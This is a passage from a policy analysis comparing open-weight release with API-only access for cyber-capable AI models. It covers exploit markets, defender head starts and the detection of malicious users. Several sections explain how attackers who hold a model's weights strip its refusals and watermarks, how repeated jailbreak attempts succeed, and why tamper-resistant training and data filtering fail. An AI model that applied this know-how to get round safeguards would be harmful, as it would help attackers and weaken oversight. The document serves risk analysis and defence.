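Here λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, H is the yearly harm they do with the model, and ρ is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later harm. K is the difference if adversaries could never find a substitute. It includes the gains to defenders and other users, the harm from opportunistic attackers, and the harm from never being able to recall the weights. The second term grows with λ, because release helps adversaries less if they would soon have found a substitute anyway. But that term can't exceed H/ρ, so if opportunistic misuse pushes K below −H/ρ, API-only access is better however fast adversaries find substitutes.

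Commey also ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of values. In the table, higher numbers are better.

| Policy | Welfare at the starting values | The same, without the wider benefits of openness | Share of combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders (1.72 years), then open weights | −1.07 | −1.59 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | −1.85 | 43.6% |
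| API-only access | −1.46 | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards | −1.96 | −2.87 | 6.8% |

API-only access does badly at the starting values because Commey credits open models with wider benefits such as competition, privacy and local control. In the third column, every policy gets the same benefits as API-only access, so the policies differ mainly in their effects on security, and API-only access comes first. The starting values therefore support open weights as a policy for society as a whole, but they don't show that open weights make people safer from hackers.

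Commey chose the ranges to illustrate different possibilities and didn't estimate them from data, so the percentages aren't probabilities. API-only access comes first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. It does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

The model also leaves out the event that people who hold this view discuss most, the release of a downloadable model like Kimi K3, which becomes available to attackers and defenders on the same day. It assumes instead that the two groups find their substitutes independently. If downloads are the main substitute, attackers gain no head start unless something keeps defenders from using them. A ban on Chinese models in American businesses could do that, since criminals would ignore it.

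Treating a substitute as either adequate or useless is another simplification, because GLM-5.2 may be adequate for phishing but useless for an elite exploit. The same restriction could therefore delay one kind of attack by a week and another by a year.

### What defenders do with the months

Supporters of API-only access can reply that a delay of a few months is useful if defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. The delay also starts again with every new model, so as long as downloadable models lag behind, defenders with vetted access have better tools than attackers who depend on downloads.

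Commey gives a formula for how often a head start would succeed. Suppose that selected defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the company publishes the weights after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey initially sets μ at 2.5, which means defenders need nearly five months on average. With the four-month head start from Halstead and Righetti's survey, their chance of success is about 50%, and with a full year it is 70%. If adversaries need only four months on average, which is close to the measured lag, these figures fall to 38% and 45%. Keeping the weights closed for longer would then barely help, and defenders would have to work faster.

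Anthropic says the bottleneck for defenders is now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic has not said how many of these they have fixed. It has since invited about 150 more organisations, though it thinks hundreds of thousands will probably need the most advanced tools.

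The White House announced its own effort, a clearing house called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It collects flaws found with AI, decides which are most urgent and passes them to the government and to companies that run critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

To show that the delay protects people, Anthropic and its partners could publish when they found each flaw, when a patch appeared and how many machines had installed it. When an open model as strong as Mythos arrives, researchers could test it on the software versions people are running. If it finds few of the original flaws, defenders used the time well. Since flaws may also disappear through ordinary updates, researchers could run the same test on similar software from outside Project Glasswing. If the open model finds just as few flaws there, the head start made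 no difference.

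## What happens to safeguards once an attacker holds the weights

Someone who steals a closed model is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open one. The thief leaves most of the provider's safeguards behind and can alter the rest.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, usage limits and bans | The provider's accounts and servers | Gone |
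| Classifiers that check requests, replies or activations | Extra software running beside the model | Gone |
| Logs and investigators | Traffic through the provider | Gone |
| Repairs after a jailbreak | The provider's power to replace the model | Never reach the stolen copy |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Remain until the thief suppresses them |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The weights | Remain until the thief fills them |

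De Gregorio (2025) writes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that someone running a model privately can also switch off its watermarks, the hidden signals that identify its output. Investigators then struggle to trace an attack back to a particular model.

Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". He is nearly right about refusals, but adding an ability the model never had is harder than removing its refusals.

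### One model with two sets of safeguards

Protection against misuse can depend heavily on safeguards outside a model's weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show. With its classifiers set to block requests, Fable 5 made no progress on any of the hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, although nobody in these tests was trying to evade the classifiers. A thief who copied the weights would not get those classifiers and would have, in effect, Mythos 5.

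Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. For cybersecurity, it lists only the Mythos score.

A stolen copy would still refuse some requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for bad behaviour, including cooperation with misuse, and found a low level, similar to Opus 4.8's. The model would therefore probably refuse an openly criminal request. But it has to help defenders find and exploit flaws in their own systems, so it can't refuse everything that looks like hacking. A thief who posed as a defender, as the GTG-1002 spies did, might get a lot of help without altering the model.

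The thief could also keep trying to get past the model's refusals, because no provider could ban them. At the 8.5% failure rate from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's refusals, 40 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915⁴⁰). Real attempts resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard took a week to get past the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 through conversation.

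### Why refusals come off easily

A model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it, much more briefly, to decline certain requests. This later training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge, and the knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study in which Jain and colleagues compare such training to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

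An attacker who has the weights can bypass the model's safeguards in two general ways. They can train the model further so that it complies, or change its internal activity to suppress the patterns associated with refusing. Both methods uncover an ability the developer has already paid to create, which takes far less effort than building it.

In May 2026, the *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of open models. According to the report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. A version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details and answered a question about releasing a poisonous gas indoors. The *Financial Times* itself also removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten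 minutes, without specialist hardware.

The ten-minute figure applies only to the Meta model. The developer of the software the newspaper used said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

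These tests show that the models stopped refusing, but not whether the answers were correct, whether the malicious code worked, or how much ability the models lost in the process.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of safeguards by applying nine kinds of alteration to 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model and kind of alteration, they tested 40 variations and selected the most harmful result in which the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of alteration.

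An attacker can also ruin a model by altering it carelessly. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Another weakness is in their harm ratings, because an exploit that looks convincing on the page can fail on a real computer.

### From a downloaded model to a stolen one

A thief could alter a stolen model in the same ways, because the methods work on the weights however the attacker got them. The main doubt is whether this holds for much larger models. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Forkast, which is 40 times as many. The leading closed models may be at least as large as Kimi K3.

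Size hasn't protected models so far. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion weights received a harm rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same kind of attack.

Researchers who evaluated Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 judged its abilities in dangerous areas to be similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that an expert could cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours' work.

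There appear to be no published tests of this kind on the weights of a leading Claude or GPT model. Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained refusals into their models more thoroughly than Moonshot or Meta did. A thief might also take longer to get the model running without the instructions and compatible software that usually come with an open model. Both could mean more work for the thief, but neither is evidence that the refusals would hold.

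### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal knowledge that was never in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter searched for risky biological terms and discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler filter passed some of the suspicious documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

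Researchers filtered a subject out of the models' training data, then attacked the models by training them on that subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text. Earlier defences, which were added after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps at most.

This result depends on how the attacker trains the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retested the strictly filtered model at different training speeds. At one speed, its score on a test of risky biology rose from 41% to 62% in about 126 steps. Steps can differ in size between experiments, so 126 and 10,000 aren't strictly comparable, but 10,000 is clearly not a guaranteed minimum.

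Filtering also does little if the attacker supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers, the models used them well. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects solved this problem, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined the passages with further training.

They concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and think the real obstacle may be getting good training material. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests used in this field cost more than $200,000 to make. That would be too expensive for a hobbyist, but not for a state that had already stolen a frontier model.

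Filtering might be more useful to a company that keeps its weights closed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and let trusted users connect it to a separate database. A thief who copied only the weights would not get the database. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method, which confines knowledge of a subject to designated weights during training so that the developer can remove them. The removal resisted retraining in small tests, including one on biology articles from Wikipedia, but the method makes training less efficient. If it worked for hacking knowledge, Anthropic could serve the public a copy without those weights and keep the complete model on fewer, better-guarded machines.

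### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's retraining during the model's training. Hossain and colleagues found that a version of Llama protected with TAR scored 0.12 lower on their worst-case harm rating, but it scored only 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. They also rebuilt seven defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

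The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. One defence, tuned for that attack, cut a small model's harm rating from 0.56 to 0.07. This could stop customers from accidentally damaging a model's safeguards, as sometimes happens during ordinary retraining. But someone who has stolen the weights is unlikely to stop at a weak attack.

Rosati and colleagues found a more effective way to obstruct retraining, but also proved that it has a limit. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the largest safe step is about 1/L, where L measures how sharply the model's error can curve as the weights change. Their method rewrites a few parts of the model to make L enormous while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. Safe steps are then too small to have any effect, and larger ones wreck the model. With a strong enough setting, the method stopped ordinary retraining on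 models with up to 20 billion weights.

An attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. If the defence has raised the controlling values in the weights to a maximum of M, a model k times larger can bring them down to

M^(1/k).

If M is 10,000, doubling the model's size lowers the maximum to 100, and quadrupling the size lowers it to 10. Rosati and colleagues prove that this applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing retraining. A state could afford the extra computing, though it would burden a lone hacker.

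These defences also may not help against theft, because researchers designed them for models about to be published. A company can harden the copy it releases, but its own researchers need an unhardened copy they can keep training. If a thief takes that copy, the hardening makes no difference.

### Can either method work for hacking?

Most of the encouraging results on filtering come from biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to obey harmful requests. Hacking depends on some precise facts, such as the details of a known technique, but much of it relies on skills that a model also learns from ordinary programming.

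Offensive cybersecurity skills overlap even more closely with defensive ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists the two side by side, and its entries for writing attack tools and writing security tools are nearly identical except for their purpose. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), checking a patch and analysing a device's built-in software share foundations with automated zero-day exploitation, so trying to remove the exploitation skill can damage the defensive ones. In the experiments in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), it took about 4,000 additional security documents to keep a model from refusing harmless cybersecurity questions, whereas general text had been enough in the biology version.

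Some researchers have reduced models' hacking ability with little effect on their other abilities. The method in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) greatly reduced a model's performance on questions about offensive hacking, with little effect on general computing. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), a model's score on a cybersecurity test fell from 43% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, while its general knowledge score fell by less than one percentage point.

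Multiple-choice questions test a model's knowledge of hacking, though, and a model could fail them and still find a flaw by working through a program. The method that lowered the score to 26% also leaves the weights unchanged and is applied while the model runs, so a thief could run the model without it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that none reliably removes knowledge from a model when attackers may have access to the model itself.

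Strong models may also acquire dangerous skills that nobody taught them directly. Anthropic had Mythos-class models predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a task in gene therapy research. They beat specialised protein models, though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. If general reasoning can produce such a skill in biology, filtering a list of hacking techniques out of the training data probably won't keep a strong programming model from working some of them out.

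A model that is weak at hacking to begin with gives better protection. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at hacking puzzles and dangerous biology. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even with OpenAI's advanced training methods, the larger model did not reach the "High" danger level in either field. So retraining can't turn every model into an expert hacker. But a thief who stole Mythos wouldn't need to train it to hack, because Anthropic already supplies it to defenders for its hacking skills.

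### The price of the extra step

The remaining obstacle to misusing a stolen frontier model is probably its refusals. The 15 chips that could hold the 2-terabyte model described earlier would cost $450 for ten hours, at $3 per chip per hour. Retraining takes more memory than running a model. If it needed ten times as many chips, ten hours would cost $4,500. Forty attempts, the most that Hossain and colleagues allowed for each kind of alteration, would cost $180,000 and take about 17 days if run one after another.

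These are rough assumptions, and the work requires someone who knows how to train large models. A lone hacker with $10,000 could pay for two attempts. A criminal group with $1 million could pay for all 40 attempts, and a state could easily afford them. The 17 days are also a small part of the thief's lead of about six months over open models.

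## Whether skilled attackers can sell exploits to everyone else

Someone who gets past a provider's safeguards, or runs a stolen copy of the model, can write exploits and sell them. API-only access mainly stops less skilled people, but they don't need the model if they can buy the exploits. A few skilled sellers could therefore undo much of the protection. Many of Halstead and Righetti's respondents worried about such sales, or elite exploits as a service.

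Selling an exploit differs from selling access to a model, because requests from resold accounts, and from hacking tools that run on stolen accounts, still pass through the provider's systems. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes one such tool, MONST3R-AI, whose buyers paste in stolen keys, set a spending limit and supply a list of targets. Antipov's *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (2026) reports that hackers offer AI attack tools by subscription and mentions a price of $8. A provider can stop a tool like MONST3R-AI from working by disabling the keys, but it can't stop people from using an exploit they have already bought.

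### How many buyers cancel the protection?

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people want a powerful exploit and can't build one without AI. The API's safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 get through. Three of those 50 each sell the exploit to 50 of the people the safeguards stopped. The number of people with an exploit rises to 50 + 3 × 50, or 200.

The last column of the table assumes that each person with an exploit has an independent 0.1% chance of releasing a destructive worm.

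| New buyers per seller | People with an exploit | Share of the 1,000 still without one | Chance of at least one worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 80 | 92% | 8% |
| 50 | 200 | 80% | 18% |
| 150 | 500 | 50% | 39% |
| 317 | about 1,000 | 0% | 63% |

With 50 buyers per seller, the safeguards still keep the exploit from 80% of the people who want it, but a worm is more than three times as likely as without resale. The protection disappears at about 317 buyers per seller.

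Better safeguards also limit resale, as long as the sellers depend on the API. If the safeguards stopped 99% of people, 10 would get through. With the same 6% chance of each becoming a seller and 50 buyers per seller, the expected total, including buyers, would fall from 200 to 40. The chance that nobody became a seller would be 54% for the group of 10 (0.94¹⁰), compared with about 5% for the group of 50.

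Counting people with exploits leaves out part of the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also consider how often each attacker tries, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI increased all of these, but did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. Resale can likewise make existing attackers more dangerous as well as adding new ones, because a bought exploit may work better than anything the buyer could have made.

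### Why destructive worms depend on a rare kind of exploit

Amateurs used to be able to launch major worm attacks. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, reached about 50 million and, by one estimate, took one person two weeks to write. Microsoft and others then filtered email better and got users to install patches regularly. In Halstead and Righetti's data, the only major worm attacks since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used exploits from the US National Security Agency.

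Each part of the definition of an elite exploit matters to someone building a worm. An exploit that needs no click lets the worm spread without anyone making a mistake. Running code remotely lets it install itself on the next machine. Administrator rights let it destroy backups as well as files, and a flaw in widely used software gives it enough machines to infect.

The other parts are much easier to get. Halstead and Righetti report that code for encrypting or wiping a victim's files typically sells for about $1,000, and the other software in the two worms was free. By contrast, NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue, the most important of the leaked exploits, and writing the code to use it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this work cost $182,000 if one person did it and $910,000 if five did.

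They accept that a worm might do severe damage without an elite exploit, perhaps by combining several weaker exploits or by infecting the computers of people who visit a popular website. If so, controlling elite exploits would address only part of the danger.

### The leak behind WannaCry and NotPetya

By 2012, the NSA had EternalBlue, an exploit for a file-sharing feature of Windows, and it used the exploit for spying for at least five years. About 400 million systems were vulnerable. Sometime before 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for anyone to use.

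North Korean hackers were already working on WannaCry before the leak. Security researchers had found an early version in February that couldn't spread by itself, and EternalBlue made that possible. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom, and searched local networks and random internet addresses for more machines to infect. It infected about 230,000 machines and caused about $1 billion in damage. The damage could have been much greater, but after seven hours a researcher found an accidental kill switch that stopped it from encrypting more systems.

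Russian hackers released NotPetya on 27 June. They broke into the maker of an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and infected its customers. From there, NotPetya spread inside company networks with EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It also stole passwords, which let it infect machines that had the patch. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files. Although the hackers had designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, it spread to international companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, and to companies in Russia.

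Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage. One study behind that estimate attributes $1.8 billion to eight companies that the worm hit directly and $7.3 billion to lost revenue further down their supply chains.

The 2017 leak partly supports the resale argument, because within weeks it gave other hackers the work of one of the world's best hacking teams. But the two groups that did the damage worked for states. No lone hacker or criminal gang launched a comparable worm, although anyone could download the exploit for free. Another worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down after it drew press attention.

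Halstead and Righetti therefore think that building a worm takes considerable skill even for someone who has an elite exploit. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker who already had such an exploit could finish the worm within a year.

| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Lone professional hacker | 8% | 0% | 7% |
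| Team of ten experienced hackers | 33% | 5% | 50% |

By these estimates, most buyers in the invented example couldn't make a worm from what they bought. AI could change that, because a model that writes exploits well would probably also help with the rest of the worm. But buyers who needed a model for this and had no adequate open-weight one would again face a provider's safeguards.

### Why the Shadow Brokers couldn't sell

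The Shadow Brokers had tried to make money before they gave the tools away. In 2016, they held an auction with a stated target of $560 million and received bids of about $1,000. In January 2017, they offered individual tools for hundreds of thousands of dollars and again drew little interest. They never put EternalBlue up for sale, so the auction didn't test what buyers would have paid for it.

Buyers had good reasons to stay away. They didn't know exactly what they would get or whether the sellers would deliver it. Losing bidders wouldn't get their money back, and such a public sale was bound to attract the authorities.

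Private sales have some of the same problems. A buyer wants to test an exploit before paying, but a seller who hands it over for testing has given away the product. Suppose half the exploits on offer work, and a working one is worth $100,000 to the buyer. A buyer who can't tell which ones work loses money on average by paying more than $50,000. A seller who spent $70,000 making a working exploit will refuse to sell at that price, so a larger share of the exploits still on offer don't work. Economists call this a market for lemons, and it makes resale harder, especially between strangers.

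### Who can afford an exploit?

But criminals do sell exploits to each other. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) gives prices from BI.ZONE, a Russian security company that monitors underground forums. Halstead and Righetti's report covers the more expensive legal and semi-legal markets. These include brokers such as Crowdfense, which buy exploits from researchers and resell them, usually to governments.

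| What is on offer | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for known flaws in web software | $500–$10,000 | BI.ZONE |
| Zero-day exploits for corporate equipment, for running code remotely or for gaining higher privileges | $50,000 to $100,000 or more | BI.ZONE |
| Software makers' rewards for a no-click takeover of one type of device | $100,000–$1 million | Halstead and Righetti |
| Spyware that uses powerful exploits | $100,000–$800,000 per infected device | Halstead and Righetti |
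| Elite exploits bought by brokers | $1 million to $7 million or $9 million | Halstead and Righetti |

(Halstead and Righetti give the brokers' highest price as $7 million in one place and $9 million in another.)

A lone professional hacker with $10,000 can buy only exploits for known flaws. A criminal group with $1 million can buy several zero-days, but even the cheapest elite exploit would use up its whole budget. For now, most of the people an API's safeguards would stop can't afford the most dangerous exploits.

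A seller could lower the price by finding more customers. If 100 buyers split the price of a $1 million exploit, each would pay $10,000. Oleg Skulkin, who heads BI.ZONE's threat intelligence team, says prices do fall as sellers admit more buyers. But every buyer who uses the exploit risks exposing it. Once defenders notice it and the software's maker writes a patch, the exploit loses much of its value to everyone else. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti think sellers are unlikely to sell such an exploit more than once.

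Spyware companies sell their customers access to particular phones but keep the exploit code, so they can use the same exploit for many customers. A criminal seller could do the same for extortionists, who may care only about getting into a victim's network. But someone who wants to build a worm needs the code itself, because the worm has to carry the exploit from machine to machine.

### Would a seller supply a worm builder?

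Many sellers would probably prefer not to sell exploits for use in worms, because a worm quickly reveals the exploit to defenders and may lead the police to everyone involved. The Ukrainian criminals behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Russia seldom prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident.

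Worms aren't an especially good way to make money, either. The payment addresses for WannaCry received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in its code and payment system. By comparison, North Korean hackers recently stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange. A seller who deals with profit-seeking criminals might therefore never supply someone who is building a worm.

This restraint depends on sellers knowing their buyers and caring what they do, and some advertisements suggest that not all sellers do. BI.ZONE's study of zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026 found that some included tools for locating vulnerable systems or ready-made lists of websites, which would make mass attacks easier. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that some sellers claimed that anywhere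 from a few thousand to more than a million devices were potentially vulnerable. Those claims may be exaggerated, and a million is well short of the 10 million in the definition of an elite exploit.

A buyer can also pass the exploit on. Someone who doesn't want money can publish it for free, and then price doesn't limit who can get it. In 2026, an anonymous researcher released exploits for 23 unpatched flaws in programs including Firefox, Docker and VLC without first telling the developers. OpenNET's *Раскрыты эксплоиты для 23 неисправленных уязвимостей в FFmpeg, VLC, Firefox, Docker, PHP* reports that the researcher found the flaws with help from an OpenAI model but said that all but one of the exploits were handwritten.

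### How long an exploit stays useful

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for EternalBlue, and NotPetya 105 days after. By then, the exploit would have been much less useful to a spy agency going after careful targets, but a worm builder could still use it to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched machines.

Unpatched flaws may also stay secret for a long time. BI.ZONE could search for matching public descriptions for 70% of the zero-day advertisements it studied. By November 2026, it had found none for 77% of those, or about 54% of all the advertisements. Sellers had posted nearly half of these unmatched advertisements in the first half of the year. However, some may have been fakes, with no flaw to describe.

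AI may shorten this period by helping defenders find the same flaws. In October 2026, two security teams using AI found critical flaws in PHP, software that runs on about 70% of websites. People had failed for two decades to turn these flaws into a working attack. The teams told the PHP Foundation, but Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that technical details leaked well before a patch was ready. According to the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. The patches still depended on a few overstretched people, with volunteers doing much of the work, and the first patch didn't cover older versions.

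AI can also speed up attacks on flaws that already have a patch, because the patch reveals where the flaw was. In Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos on recently disclosed Windows flaws, the model produced its first demonstration exploit 31 minutes after the patch became available. A seller with a similar model could offer an exploit on the day a flaw becomes public, before most users have installed the patch.

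### Does AI make exploits cheap enough to resell?

The AI security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build an exploit for Google's Chrome browser in six days. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the exploit combined three flaws, which Google has since fixed, to run code on Windows. XBOW's staff are specialists, so this wasn't the work of an ordinary hacker. It wasn't an elite exploit either, because a browser exploit normally requires the victim to visit a web page. Still, it suggests that skilled people can use a model behind an API to make valuable exploits quickly.

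Making exploits faster could remove more than one of the obstacles to resale. A seller who has spent a year on an exploit has good reason to charge a lot and choose buyers carefully, because one careless customer could ruin it. If the seller could make another within a week, they could charge less, sell to more people and give each buyer a different exploit. If defenders discovered one, the others would still work. The seller would still fear the police, but would have much less to lose from a patch.

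Halstead and Righetti see a similar possibility in 2017. North Korea and Russia may have lacked elite exploits of their own, or they may have been saving them for spying. If they were saving them, the leak gave them other exploits they didn't mind losing. Cheap AI-made exploits could give many more attackers the same option.

Prices on criminal markets had not shown such a change by August 2026. BI.ZONE found them stable and suggested that known AI tools couldn't yet write a complete working exploit, so attackers still had to pay specialists. That may be true of the tools criminals ordinarily use, but it is hard to reconcile with XBOW's result or Anthropic's tests of Mythos. Prices could also stay stable while supply grew, if demand grew just as fast. BI.ZONE also found that sellers were moving from forums to private channels, where outsiders see fewer of their prices.

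There is some evidence that criminals or spies make exploits with AI, but much less that they trade them. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) describes an exploit that Google reported in May 2026 as the first known zero-day exploit that an attacker had developed using AI. XBOW's exploit came from researchers, and an anonymous author gave away the 23 exploits. None of these reports documents the sale of an AI-made exploit. Such sales could still be taking place unnoticed, because sellers don't have to say how they made an exploit, and BI.ZONE's figures don't separate AI-made exploits from others.

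Falling prices would probably be the clearest public sign that resale was becoming a serious problem. Halstead and Righetti argue that if ordinary hackers could make elite exploits, there would be far more suppliers and prices would quickly collapse. A smaller group of skilled sellers using AI could also lower prices, but more slowly. If the price of a zero-day fell from $50,000 to the $10,000 a lone hacker can spend, many people the API's safeguards had stopped could buy one.

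## Whether providers can tell attackers from security researchers

Security researchers write exploits too, and their requests to a model can look just like those of hackers who sell exploits. A provider that refuses both groups keeps a useful tool from the people who get flaws repaired, but its safeguards do little against skilled attackers if it answers both. The provider therefore has to work out who is asking and why, often from a request that doesn't include that information.

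### Why defenders write exploits

Suppose a researcher finds a way to crash a popular mail server. Many crashes are harmless, so the researcher tries to use this one to take control of the machine. If that works, the researcher has an exploit and can send it to the server's maker as proof that the flaw is serious. The maker can also use it to test the patch. An attacker would develop the exploit the same way, then use it on somebody else's server or sell it.

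Providers can infer the purpose of some requests from their content. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* classed ransomware code and bulk data theft as having almost no defensive use, and customers couldn't get the blocks on such requests lifted through the ordinary application. Dual-use requests are harder to judge because they serve attackers and defenders equally well.

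OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company handles a request for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. The model refuses an ordinary account or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions, but gives a verified defender the exploit. If the user then asks to try it on a live system, the model refuses even the verified defender, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialist testers, complies. The request doesn't identify the system's owner, and the responses differ because of what OpenAI already knows about the account.

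Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it did not have safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level hacking ability to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Fable 5, launched the same month, had classifiers that avoided this problem by also blocking defenders' dual-use work.

### What a provider can find out about the user

OpenAI says broader access depends on greater confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. A provider can also look at the account's history and what the user does with the answer.

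Checking passports discourages people who want to stay anonymous and makes it harder for banned users to return, but it doesn't reveal what a user intends to do. One of the undergraduates whom Anthropic traced to a Chinese-speaking hacking group was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Checking that student's name and university would probably have found nothing wrong.

A provider could also ask a company to prove that it controls a website before the model tests it. This helps prevent attacks on live systems, but it is much less useful against exploits in widely used software, because anyone can install a copy and test it. Someone building a worm, for example, could do all the development on their own machines. Meanwhile, honest researchers regularly examine products they don't own, and many software makers pay them for it through bug bounties.

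An account's long record of security work makes its requests more believable, but someone who steals the account gets the record too. Beginners have no record, and neither do experienced researchers who have just switched providers.

The best clue may be what the user does after getting an exploit. A researcher might ask for help with a patch or a report to the software's maker, while an attacker might adapt the exploit to a list of strangers' servers. But by then the provider has already supplied the exploit, and it sees the next step only if the user keeps using the model. Keeping a flaw secret isn't suspicious in itself, because researchers do so while the maker works on a patch, and some legally sell exploits to brokers.

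Attackers can fake several of these clues, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are malicious. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 95 attackers and 9,999 innocent users. Only 0.94% of the 10,094 flags are right. The detector is accurate by most standards, but attackers are so rare that the wrongly flagged users far outnumber them.

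If the provider bans everyone the detector flags, it loses about 105 honest customers for each attacker. If an investigator spends half an hour on each case instead, the work takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years for one person.

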